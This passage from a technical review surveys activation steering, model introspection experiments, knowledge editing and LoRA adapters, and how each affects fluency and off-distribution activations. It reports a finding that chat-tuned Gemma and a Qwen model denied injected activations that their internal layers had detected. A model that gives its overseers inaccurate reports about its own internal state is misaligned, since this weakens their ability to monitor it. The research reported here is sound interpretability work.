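The equivalent in a language model would be a steered chatbot that writes well on every test prompt but gives a strange answer when a conversation contains some particular detail. Ruling this out is infeasible because it would require testing every possible context. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in varied contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null-space.

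They also give some evidence that divergence predicts failures in new settings. They trained small networks to classify artificial data, learned interventions on one group of classes, and tested them on another. Over 30 runs, the Earth Mover's Distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy on the second group. Accuracy was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the distance.

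The runs used three different training objectives, however, two of which penalized moving away from natural activations. This penalty may have improved accuracy in some way other than by reducing the distance. The experiment therefore supports using distance as a warning sign but doesn't establish that distance causes the failures.

### Why harm depends on the claim

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on what someone wants to conclude. Suppose a unit adds its two inputs, 2 and 3, to give 5. A shift of [4, −4] changes the inputs to 6 and −1, but the total is still 5. The shift doesn't affect a claim about the unit's output, but it reverses the result if the claim is that the second input contributes more than the first.

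Researchers may push activations off-distribution deliberately, for example by moving them along a direction to test whether later layers ignore it.

Grant and colleagues suggest a test for cases where any change in the output counts as harmful. The researcher takes the part of the altered activation that lies outside a flat patch fitted to its natural neighbours, and adds that part to many natural activations. If the outputs stay the same, the divergence counts as harmless. The test is approximate and can miss dormant changes.

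The test's result also depends on which output the researcher examines. In the toy network, the leftover part for the first steered input is [0, 0, 0, −0.5]. Adding it to the four natural activations changes none of their classes, so a researcher who checked only the final answer would conclude that it was harmless. But it raises the scores of the two class-A activations from 0.25 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, because u₃ is now active in both. A researcher who checked the scores would see the change. Checking whether text is still fluent is closer to checking the final answer than to checking the scores.

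### Models that report an injected vector

Some language models can report in fluent prose that someone has altered their activations. When such a report is reliable, something in the network must have responded to the intervention even though the text stayed fluent.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) tested this with Anthropic's Claude models. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded the activations for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, then subtracted the average for other words to get a vector representing a concept such as dust or poetry. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

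An answer counted as a success only if it said that there was an injected thought, named the right concept, reported the detection before mentioning the concept, and was coherent. The order matters because a steered model might otherwise infer the injection from its own odd choice of words.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it made no false claims. The vectors also didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose usual answer was "no", so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result. The model mostly failed to report weak injections, while very strong ones produced garbled text. At some strengths in between, the model could write coherently and still report the intervention.

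Random vectors had a weaker effect. The model reported nothing until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength used in the main test, and even then it reported something in only 9 of 100 trials. This suggests that the reports don't depend only on how far an activation has moved from the natural distribution. The model may be responding to a concept that doesn't belong in the context, since an activation that represents poetry would be ordinary in a conversation about poetry.

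Researchers have since found the ability in open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts, mainly with Google's Gemma3-27B. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report vectors injected at a single token, then tested it on concepts that weren't in the training data.

| Study | Model | Success with an injection | False positives |
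|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B, before chat training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma3-27B, chat version | 10.8% | 0% |
| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Chat version with refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Fonseca Rivera | 7B model, before training | 0.4% | 6.7% |
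| Fonseca Rivera | 7B model, after training | 85% | 0% |

The success rates aren't directly comparable, because Lindsey's requires the model to identify the right concept, while the Gemma figures only require it to report an injection. Each rate also has to be compared with the false positive rate. Before chat training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so its answers gave no information about whether an injection had occurred.

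Models that detect an injection also often name the wrong concept. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found this in both a Qwen model and a Llama model, with "apple" a common wrong guess, even though neither model gave a false positive in its control trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). Noticing something unusual therefore seems partly separate from identifying it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* supports this by showing that the two abilities depend mostly on different layers in Gemma.

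A model's failure to report an injection doesn't show that its activations are natural. In Gemma, some internal features promote the answer "no" by default, and other features suppress these when they respond to an injection. If they respond too weakly, the model still answers "no". Removing the direction associated with refusals raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% at the same steering strength, so the chat version had been denying many injections that it could have reported.

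*Latent Introspection* (2026) found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B after injecting a concept into an earlier part of the conversation. The model denied the injection in its written answers, but its intermediate layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last few layers. When the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection might work, sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. But in Llama-3.3-70B, adding a document in favour of introspection raised false positives to 97%. A model's reports about its activations can therefore depend as much on the prompt as on the activations.

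Some models react to steering without being asked about it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes Llama-3.3-70B drifting off topic under steering, then writing something like "Wait, that's not right" and returning to the question. Internal features linked to self-correction were already more active than usual during the off-topic part. The model could have reacted to the off-topic text it had already written, so this doesn't show that it detected its altered activations.

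Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, avoided the problem of meaningful vectors by using random changes. They showed eight models two copies of a sentence and disturbed the activations for one copy, either by setting random entries to zero and enlarging the rest or by adding random noise. Then they asked each model which copy had been disturbed. When the disturbance was strong enough, every model was right in around 80% of cases or more, and most reached 100%.

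To find out whether the disturbance had broken the models, the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked an easy question, such as which was about animals. Each model had a range of strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer at least 95% of the easy questions correctly. When the researchers showed a single undisturbed sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it, no model said "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. With disturbances at the top of the range, most models said "yes" to at least 66% of sentences with zeroed entries and 95.9% of those with added noise.

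Fornasiere and colleagues also tested whether the models were just detecting that the disturbed sentence had become less probable. For most models, the second copy of the sentence was more probable with the disturbance than without it. A perplexity check on that copy would therefore have missed the disturbance, even though the models detected it. The check would have been easy to pass, since the prompt already contained an undisturbed copy of the sentence and the models could predict the second from the first. The experiment also used one-word answers, so it doesn't show whether the same disturbances would make longer text less fluent.

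## Weight edits and adapters

For a steering vector, the natural baseline is the distribution of activations in the same model without steering. Changing the weights creates a second model with its own distribution, so calling its activations off-distribution is ambiguous unless the writer says which distribution they are being compared with.

One option is to compare the modified model's activations with the original model's on the same inputs. This shows whether the activations moved, but not whether the change did harm. Suppose fine-tuning a simple network doubles one layer's output and halves the next layer's input weights. The network gives the same answers, although the activation between the two layers is twice as large.

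The other option is to compare against the distribution of activations that the later layers were trained on. If someone edits one layer and freezes the rest, this is still the original distribution. If fine-tuning updates every layer, the later ones adjust to the shifted activations, so distance from the original distribution is a poor guide to damage. An adapter in a single layer is an intermediate case, because the later layers stay frozen but training adjusts the adapter until those layers make good predictions from its output, at least on the training text.

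A fine-tuned model can therefore write fluently with activations that differ from the original's. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports such differences after training on a narrow subject. Weights can also grow without obvious damage. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) found that further pre-training, full fine-tuning and LoRA all increased the norms of the updated matrices in Llama-2-7B (the square root of the sum of each matrix's squared entries). They believe this did no harm because all the matrices grew together.

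### How a single edit works

Knowledge editing changes a single fact in a model, such as a country's capital, by altering a few weight matrices. ROME and related methods choose a layer important for recalling facts and change W, the second matrix of the layer's feed-forward network. They treat W as a lookup table. Its input at the last token of the subject is the key, k, and its output, W k, is the value, which carries the fact into the residual stream.

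Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, explain the procedure with the false fact that the capital of Malaysia is Singapore. The method first uses gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model complete "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". No weights change at this stage. It then alters W so that the key k produces v. In the simplest version, the update is

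ΔW = r kᵀ / (kᵀk), where r = v − W k

For any input x, the layer's output then shifts by

ΔW x = r (kᵀx) / (kᵀk)

The shift always lies along r, so a rank-one edit acts like a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. The edit adds all of r when the input is the key k, and nothing when the input is at right angles to k. If k is [3, 4], then kᵀk is 25, and the input [5, 0] gets 15/25 of r even if it has nothing to do with Malaysia.

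To limit such side effects, ROME uses a matrix C that records how keys vary in ordinary text. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) gives the full update as

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This version favours directions that ordinary keys rarely use. It also divides by a number that depends on the key, so the update can be very large when that number is very small.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) tracks the denominator in ROME's update formula and the size of the update. ROME edits about Sri Lanka and Germany left both in their usual ranges, and the model still worked normally. An edit that moved China to Antarctica raised perplexity 50-fold. The prompt for that edit began with a single-token subject, a pattern that earlier work had linked to collapse. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) calls such cases "disabling edits" and describes a model that repeated one word endlessly after such an edit.

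### Perplexity as a sign of collapse

Running full benchmarks after every edit is too slow, so Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, proposed perplexity as a faster substitute. They measure the edited model's perplexity on human-written sentences from books, Wikipedia and web pages, and treat a sharp rise as a warning of collapse.

To test this, they made 23 edited versions of each of three models, with perplexities from the original level to about 50,000. Versions with higher perplexity generally did worse on the benchmarks. They then classed any model with a perplexity above 1,000 as collapsed. A single ROME edit collapsed GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama-2-7B in 21. The table gives the worst case for each model, with its accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning on which guessing scores 0.5.

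| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | PIQA before | PIQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68 | 179,838 | 0.708 | 0.527 |
| GPT-J | 50 | 184,391 | 0.754 | 0.519 |
| Llama-2-7B | 37 | 7,751 | 0.785 | 0.509 |

Perplexity also revealed a collapse that n-gram entropy did not. After an edit that credited Microsoft with an Apple product called Motion, GPT-2 XL had a perplexity of 6,275 and scored only 0.546 on PIQA. Its entropy was 612, not far below the 643 of a version that still worked, because the broken model's text wasn't especially repetitive.

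Yang and colleagues intend perplexity to detect only drastic changes, and their results show that it can miss a large loss of ability. They made 107 ordinary edits to Llama-2-7B with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each edit over several layers. Perplexity rose from 37 to 100, a tenth of the threshold for collapse, but the share of open factual questions that the model answered correctly fell from 18.6% to 1.2%. These experiments didn't measure activations, so they link high perplexity to lost ability but don't show whether the activations had become unnatural.

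### What accumulates over many edits

Each edit adds an update to weights that earlier edits have already changed. The combined norm of equally large updates grows with the square root of their number if they point in unrelated directions, and in proportion to their number if they all point the same way. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* derives exponential growth under assumptions drawn from measurements. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), the norm of an edited matrix rose from 105.5 to 20,947 over a long series of edits.

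Gupta and colleagues made 2,000 ROME edits to layer 17 of GPT-2 XL, then measured the model's activations on a million tokens of Wikipedia. The activation vectors kept their usual length up to the edited layer, but by layer 40 they were about half as long as in the unedited model.

The activations also shifted. Simple classifiers could identify almost perfectly which layer of the unedited model an activation came from, but after editing they began to misclassify activations from layers beyond the edited one. This is unusually good evidence of an off-distribution shift. The later layers were unchanged, so the reference distribution is the same for both models, and the input was ordinary prose, so garbled output can't have caused the shift. Benchmark scores and classifier accuracy fell together over the series of edits, but this doesn't show that the shift caused the lower scores, because the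 number of edits affects both.

The follow-up by Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues suggests a possible mechanism, in which a layer whose output grows outweighs the others in the residual stream. In unedited Llama-3-8B, the feed-forward output of layer 8 made up about 1% of the total length of all contributions. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, it made up almost 40%, and the edited layers together 85%. Very strong steering outweighs the prompt in a similar way.

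ENCORE combines two remedies. One penalises changes to the weights, which limits their norm. The other stops gradient descent as soon as the new answer becomes the most probable one. Without early stopping, MEMIT made Llama-3-8B give edited facts an average probability of 0.77, compared with 0.49 for facts it had learned in pre-training. The table shows n-gram entropy after 10,000 edits, where a low score means repetitive text.

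| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 443 | 373 | 517 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 542 | 561 | 532 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 540 | 367 | 505 |
| ENCORE | 560 | 524 | 524 |

In Llama-3-8B, the norm penalty raised the edits' success rate from 50% to 86% and preserved benchmark performance for longer, but it left the text as repetitive as before. Early stopping removed most of the repetition. This suggests that the repetition came largely from edits that promoted their own answers too strongly, rather than from the growth in norms. The evidence is mixed, because the two remedies helped about equally in Llama-2-7B and early stopping probably also makes each update smaller.

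### Edits that try to leave other knowledge alone

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent side effects by restricting the directions an edit can use. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia into a matrix K₀, then look for directions in which these keys have no component. A projection matrix P removes everything else from the update:

(W + ΔW P) K₀ = W K₀

In the two-entry example, suppose all the keys to be preserved lie along [1, 0]. Projection reduces the edited key [3, 4] to [0, 4], and the update becomes r [0, 4] / 16. The edited key still gets all of r, but [5, 0] now gets nothing instead of 0.6 r.

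Fang and colleagues checked whether AlphaEdit kept activations natural by recording them for 1,000 factual prompts before and after 2,000 edits. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional data as a flat map, and compared the two sets of points on the map. One of their measures was the Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. For {0, 4} and {1, 9}, it is 5, the distance from 9 to 4.

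AlphaEdit moved the activations little, while other methods moved them much more. Models edited with AlphaEdit also produced more varied text. In Llama-3-8B, n-gram entropy was 635 before editing, 622 with AlphaEdit and 437 with MEMIT. After an edit that placed Lower Assam in Romania, one model edited with MEMIT could only repeat "Romania", while the version edited with AlphaEdit gave fluent directions through Bucharest.

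The methods with smaller shifts produced better text. But t-SNE mainly preserves which points are neighbours and can distort larger distances, so distances on the map are a weak measure of distances between activations. The methods also differ in how strongly they promote the edited answers, which could independently affect fluency.

The guarantee is only approximate. Real keys vary at least slightly in every direction, so K₀ generally has no exact null space, and AlphaEdit treats directions with very little variation as if they had none. In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) found that the edited matrix's outputs for the preserved keys drifted steadily further over 2,000 edits, often by more than MEMIT's. They added a penalty for this drift and recomputed the projection every 1,000 edits, which kept the method effective after 10,000 edits. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites two other methods, EvoEdit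 and LOKI, that also adapt the null-space approach to long series of edits.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, ran AlphaEdit for longer than the original paper did. An edit counts as successful here if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The results are for Llama-3-8B.

| Number of edits | Successful edits | N-gram entropy |
|---|---|---|
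| 0 | 7.8% | 569 |
| 2,000 | 99.3% | 569 |
| 5,000 | 49.0% | 324 |
| 10,000 | 69.4% | 534 |

By 10,000 edits, entropy had nearly recovered, but the model's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1. Suresh and Hariharan found the generated text incoherent even at 2,000 edits, where the success rate matched the original paper's. They fixed a suspected fault in the released code, but the fix helped only the unedited model. They can't rule out another fault, so the edits may not have caused the incoherence, and the entropy values are also uncertain.

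They also found that AlphaEdit worked poorly on Gemma-2-2B. They attribute this to the model normalising the feed-forward network's output before adding it to the residual stream, because AlphaEdit assumes that the edited value reaches the stream unchanged.

### Adapters at and beyond their trained strength

LoRA training starts with random numbers in matrix A and zeros in matrix B. Their product is zero, so the adapter at first leaves every activation unchanged. Training then moves the activations gradually. *DeLoRA* (2025), which covers language and image models, found that LoRA-trained weights kept moving away from the pre-trained ones throughout training. Performance usually peaked after 1,000 to 1,400 steps and then declined as the weights overshot.

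Unlike a difference-in-means vector, an adapter has a natural reference strength, m = 1, the strength at which it was trained. *LARA* (2026) scaled adapters in the residual stream from 0 to 3 times their trained strength and measured perplexity on text like the training data. Between 0 and 1, perplexity moved smoothly from the original model's value to the trained model's. At the trained strength, adapters in six layers gave lower perplexity than an adapter in a single layer (1.71 against 1.96). At three times that strength, perplexity rose to 219 with the six-layer version, while it rose gradually with the single adapter.

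*LARA* attributes the difference to overshoot that compounds from layer to layer. If the adapters are linear, the second acts on an input that the first has already shifted, so part of its shift grows with the square of m. With six adapters, some terms can grow with the sixth power of m. Tripling m multiplies those terms by 729, although normalisation between layers limits the effect.

Damage can also begin below m = 1. *MixAT* (2025) scaled LoRA adapters that make a model resist malicious prompts by factors from 0 to 1.5. As the factor increased, resistance rose and performance on ordinary tasks gradually fell. *LARA* measured perplexity on text like the adapter's training data, where training should lower it, while *MixAT* tested general abilities that its adapters weren't meant to improve.

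### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found a kind of change in LoRA weights, the intruder dimension, that task scores don't reveal. Singular value decomposition expresses any matrix as a sum of terms σ u vᵀ. Each term takes the input's component along v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs the result along u. An intruder dimension is a direction u in the fine-tuned matrix whose cosine similarity with every u in the original matrix is below a chosen threshold.

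An intruder is a mixture of the original directions for which the matrix now has a strong term. Such a mixture can be nearly orthogonal to every original direction. In 4,096 dimensions, a vector spread evenly over all of them has a cosine of only 1/64 with each. LoRA produced many intruders among the ten strongest terms of its matrices, while full fine-tuning produced almost none.

In RoBERTa models, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pre-training text, a measure of forgetting, but no significant correlation with accuracy on the new task. In Llama-2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59. A further experiment tested causation by weakening the strongest intruder in each matrix. In a Llama-2-7B model trained on mathematics, cutting these intruders to 30% of their strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only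 0.1%. Strengthening intruders increased forgetting.

Perplexity on general text can therefore detect harm that accuracy on the new task misses. The adapted model's answers may still read well, since a modest rise in loss needn't produce visible errors. An intruder is a property of the weights, so finding one doesn't establish that activations are off-distribution. How far it moves an activation depends on how much of the input lies along v.

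Some adapter faults appear only after further training. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied 18 models with 9 billion parameters each, some of which had been trained about eight times on the same worked solutions. A few more training updates lowered these models' scores by 12 to 62 points, while no other model lost more than 1.7. The proposed explanation is that repetition enlarges one of LoRA's two matrices, so a small later change to the other has a larger effect on their product.

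### What lost fluency indicates for each intervention

Garbled text after steering may come from unnatural activations, from words that the vector promoted directly, or from a push that didn't suit the context.

An edit should have almost no effect on prompts unrelated to the edited fact, so garbled answers to such prompts suggest that the update was too large or that many small side effects have added up. After thousands of edits, unnatural activations probably contribute, because researchers have measured a shift in activations on ordinary text and the later layers have not been changed to handle it. If the model mostly repeats an edited answer, as with "Romania", a more direct explanation is that the edits promote that answer too strongly.

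If a model loses fluency with an adapter at its trained strength, this suggests either a problem with the training, such as too many steps, or a prompt unlike the training data. A shift from the original model's activations is weak evidence that something went wrong, because successful adapters also cause one. Scaling the adapter above its trained strength produces activations that were never tested during training, and lost fluency can then have the same causes as it does under strong steering.

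## Steering that preserves the norm

Abnormal length is the easiest fault to correct in a steered activation, because multiplying the activation by a single number restores its original length. Several steering methods therefore keep each activation's length, or norm, fixed and change only its direction. If abnormal length is a major cause of garbled text, these methods should stay fluent at strengths where simply adding a steering vector does not.

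### The case for a fixed length

In *Householder Pseudo-Rotation*, Pham and Nguyen (2024) made an early argument for steering that preserves the norm, or length, of activations. They found that activations in the same layer of a Llama-2, Llama-3 or Mistral model have roughly the same norm. They argued that adding a small vector hardly changes behaviour, while adding a large one disturbs the norms and can produce gibberish. They tested this with ITI, which adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. At a strength of 15, ITI changed whether Llama-2 chose the right answer on 8.6% of questions. At 200, it did so on 34.2%, but more often from right to wrong than the reverse.

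Addition changes different activations' lengths by different amounts. If s is the steering direction, scaled to length one, and m is the strength, then

|h + m s|² = |h|² + 2m(s·h) + m²

How much steering changes an activation's length depends on how far the activation already points in the steering vector's direction. Adding the steering vector (10, 0) to the activation (6, 8) gives (16, 8), which increases the length from 10 to 17.9. Adding it to (−6, 8) gives (4, 8), which reduces the length from 10 to 8.9.

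*Spherical Steering* (You, Deng and Chen, 2026) compared the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on true and false answers. Their average lengths differed by less than 1% at every layer, so there is no obvious reason for steering towards truth to change them. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) gives a more practical reason to preserve length. Activations grow from layer to layer, so the right length for an added vector depends on the layer, while an angle has the same meaning at every layer.

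Both papers also point out that normalisation layers discard length, which makes direction the natural thing to change. This is a weak reason to preserve length, because if the next component doesn't use an activation's length, a wrong length should not affect it.

### Renormalising and rotating

The simplest way to preserve the norm is to add the vector as usual and then rescale the result:

h' = |h| (h + m s) / |h + m s|

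Suppose the activation is (0, 10) and the added vector is (10, 0). Plain addition gives (10, 10), with length 14.1. Rescaling that to length 10 gives (7.07, 7.07). Both results point 45 degrees away from the original activation, but plain addition leaves the original component at 10, while rescaling shrinks it to 7.07.

You and colleagues rotate the activation instead. If θ is the angle between the activation and s, and t is a number from 0 to 1, their formula is

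h' = |h| [sin((1 − t)θ) h/|h| + sin(tθ) s] / sin θ

At t = 0 nothing changes, and at t = 1 the activation points exactly along s. In the example, θ is 90 degrees, so t = 0.5 gives (7.07, 7.07) again. Renormalised addition and this rotation move an activation along the same arc, but with addition the angle also depends on the activation's length. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles turns an activation of length 10 by 45 degrees and one of length 100 by only about 6. Rotation with t = 0.5 would turn both by 45 degrees. You et al. also use a gate that sets t separately for each token and rotates an activation only if it is aligned closely enough with the unwanted direction.

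Vu and Nguyen rotate within a fixed plane. One axis, b₁, is a difference-in-means direction, and the other, b₂, captures how that direction varies between layers. If p is the part of the activation that lies in the plane, steering it to the angle θ gives

h' = h − p + |p| (cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂)

This preserves the norm. The rest of the activation, q, is at right angles to the plane, so |h|² = |p|² + |q|² by Pythagoras' theorem. The formula leaves q unchanged and replaces p with a vector of the same length in the same plane, so |h| stays the same. For example, if h is (3, 4, 12) and the plane is spanned by the first two axes, then p has length 5. Steering to an angle of zero changes h to (5, 0, 12), and both vectors have length 13.

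Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, claim to prove that this formula does not preserve the norm. They set θ to zero, show that the steered activation usually differs from the original, and conclude that its length must differ too. That doesn't follow, since (3, 4, 12) and (5, 0, 12) are different vectors of equal length. Dang and Ngo assume that an angle of zero should change nothing, but in this formula θ is the angle at which p ends up, not the amount by which it turns. Their replacement formula also preserves the norm, so a difference in fluency between the two formulas would need another explanation.

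Rotating in a fixed plane also limits how far an activation can move. Reversing p turns (3, 4, 12) into (−3, −4, 12), a rotation of only about 45 degrees, because most of the activation lies outside the plane. The rotation in You et al. has no such limit. At t = 1 the activation points along s and its original direction is lost, although its length is still normal.

### Early tests of norm preservation

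Pham and Nguyen's method reflects an activation across a learned boundary between good and bad behaviour, then adjusts the angle with a small trained network. Both steps preserve the activation's norm. On Wikipedia text, Llama-3 had a word-level perplexity of 11.952 without editing and 11.956 with this method. With inference-time intervention (ITI), perplexity was 17.1 at a strength of 15 and 4,303 at a strength of 50.

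This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preserving length, because Pham and Nguyen's method edits only activations that a classifier labels as bad, whereas ITI adds its vectors regardless. A perplexity change of 0.004 suggests that their method barely altered the activations on Wikipedia text. If so, preserving length can't be the main reason perplexity changed so little.

You et al. compared their method with three kinds of steering and with example-based prompting. On TruthfulQA, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average multiple-choice score from 38.2 to 53.2, while the best alternative reached 42.1. It also gave the best combination of truth and informativeness in written answers. But when they varied the steering strength on the base version of the model, the answers lost most of their informativeness.

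| Maximum rotation | Multiple-choice accuracy | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 37.9% | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 33.9% | 59.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.7 | 41.6% | 86.1% | 42.8% |
| 1.0 | 46.2% | 96.9% | 11.7% |

All of these figures come from activations that kept their original length, so preserving the norm doesn't prevent strong steering from degrading answers. The answers may still have been fluent, since a well-written answer that commits to nothing can count as truthful but uninformative.

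In a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the gate, the combined score for truth and informativeness fell sharply once the rotation setting exceeded 0.6. With the gate, the score remained stable up to the maximum setting of 1. Both versions preserved the norm, so the difference came from choosing which tokens to steer and how far.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) comes closer to testing norm preservation itself. It compares a rotation meant to make models safer with a matched additive update that lets the norm change. The rotation scored higher on the paper's safety measure, but the additive update also moved the activations in a different pattern, and safety scores don't measure fluency.

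Eshraghi and colleagues also switched on renormalised addition, together with two other safeguards. One of these, a clamp, limits how far an activation extends along the steering direction. If the clamp acts after renormalisation, it changes the length again. For example, limiting the first entry of (7.07, 7.07) to 5 reduces the length from 10 to 8.7.

### How much lengths vary naturally

The strictest way to preserve the norm is to keep each activation's own length. A looser approach would only require a length within the model's normal range. Aparin and Gaintseva measured how wide that range is on ten collections of text, including news, stories, code and scientific papers. They report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The table shows averages over the collections at a layer three-quarters of the way through each model.

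| Tokens measured | Gemma-2-9B-it | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B (base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last one in the prompt | 52.7% | 7.2% | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| All in the prompt | 99.6% | 478.8% | 140.0% | 126.1% |
| Generated | 21.1% | 11.0% | 12.5% | 89.6% |

In the Llama and Qwen chat models, activations at comparable positions have similar lengths, which agrees with Pham and Nguyen's observation. Gemma's activations vary much more in length. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest this is because Gemma also normalises the outputs of attention and the feed-forward network. The very high figures for all prompt tokens in Llama and Qwen come largely from the first token, whose activation can be far longer than the others.

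Whether a given change in length is unusual therefore depends on the model and the token position. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, lengthening an activation of average length by 20% is a shift of 2.5 standard deviations at the last prompt token, but only 1.6 at generated tokens. In Gemma, the same change is less than one standard deviation at both positions.

### Separating direction from length

Aparin and Gaintseva then tested whether concepts are represented in an activation's direction or its length. They used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets: TruthfulQA, two sets of reviews labelled by sentiment (SST-2 and IMDB), and CivilComments, which contains toxic and non-toxic comments. For each model and dataset, they trained three linear classifiers, called probes, to recognise the concept. One probe received the full activation, another the activation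 scaled to length one, and the third only the length.

Removing the length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations. With the length alone, accuracy was between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. For sentiment in SST-2 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the length-only probe scored 53.4%, while the other two scored 92.5% and 92.4%. A linear probe on a single number can only apply a cut-off, so it would miss a concept that made some activations unusually long and others unusually short. Still, the results strongly support the claim that direction is what matters for recognising these concepts, though they don't show that changing the length is harmless.

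To test that, Aparin and Gaintseva compared six ways of steering with the same difference-in-means directions. They describe an activation by its length r, its concept score c (the cosine between the activation and s), and u, the unit direction of whatever is at right angles to s:

h = r(c s + √(1 − c²) u)

Steering replaces c with a target score γ, either exactly at every token or only on average.

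| Method | Steered activation | Keeps the length | Same score at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | h + m s | No | No |
| Renormalised addition | h + m s, rescaled to length r | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + m s, with m calculated for each token | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | r(γ s + √(1 − γ²) u) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-angle rotation | h turned towards s by a fixed angle | Yes | No |
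| Scaled spherical steering | β r(γ s + √(1 − γ²) u) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

"Spherical steering" here is a simpler relative of You and colleagues' method, with a target score and no gate. Matched addition uses

m = r(γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

and reaches exactly the same direction as spherical steering, so the two methods differ only in length. If the activation starts at right angles to s, matched addition makes it 0.5% longer at a target score of 0.1, 15% longer at 0.5 and 40% longer at 0.7.

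Aparin and Gaintseva steered each model at every token, at a single layer three-quarters of the way through. For the methods that don't fix the score at each token, they searched for the steering strength that gave the target score on average. They measured success on each dataset's own task, accuracy on 300 MMLU questions, and perplexity on human-written Wikipedia passages.

At low target scores, spherical steering and matched addition performed about equally. At high scores, spherical steering had much higher perplexity and usually lower MMLU accuracy, even though it preserved every activation's length and matched addition didn't. The task results were similar on average.

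Scaled spherical steering is the most direct test of length because it holds the direction fixed and changes only the multiplier β. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of its unsteered value, averaged over models and datasets.

| Target score | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
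| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At a target score of 0.7, making activations 20% longer than normal cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, and this length gave the lowest perplexity in every run. Task results varied by no more than 2.5 percentage points across the four values of β. At a target score of 0.1, the longer activations did very slightly worse.

The improvement at 0.7 is large but has little practical value, because perplexity was still more than 80 times normal and the models could barely predict ordinary prose. Steering this hard also helped less with the task, with an average gain at β = 1 of 3.5 points at a target score of 0.7, compared with 6.7 points at 0.5. Large models strongly affect the averages, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's perplexity at 0.7 rose to 453 times normal with β = 1 and 282 times with β = 1.2.

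Two other comparisons show that the norm is only part of the explanation. Renormalising activations after plain addition made little difference to perplexity or task results at most target scores. Fixed-angle rotation had much higher perplexity than renormalised addition at high target scores, although both preserve the norm and Aparin and Gaintseva had matched their average scores. The two methods differed in how far they rotated individual tokens' activations.

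The first token may explain some of this. When its activation has a very large norm, adding a fixed vector barely changes its direction, while a fixed-angle rotation turns it as much as any other token's activation. Repeating the comparison without steering the first token would show whether this matters.

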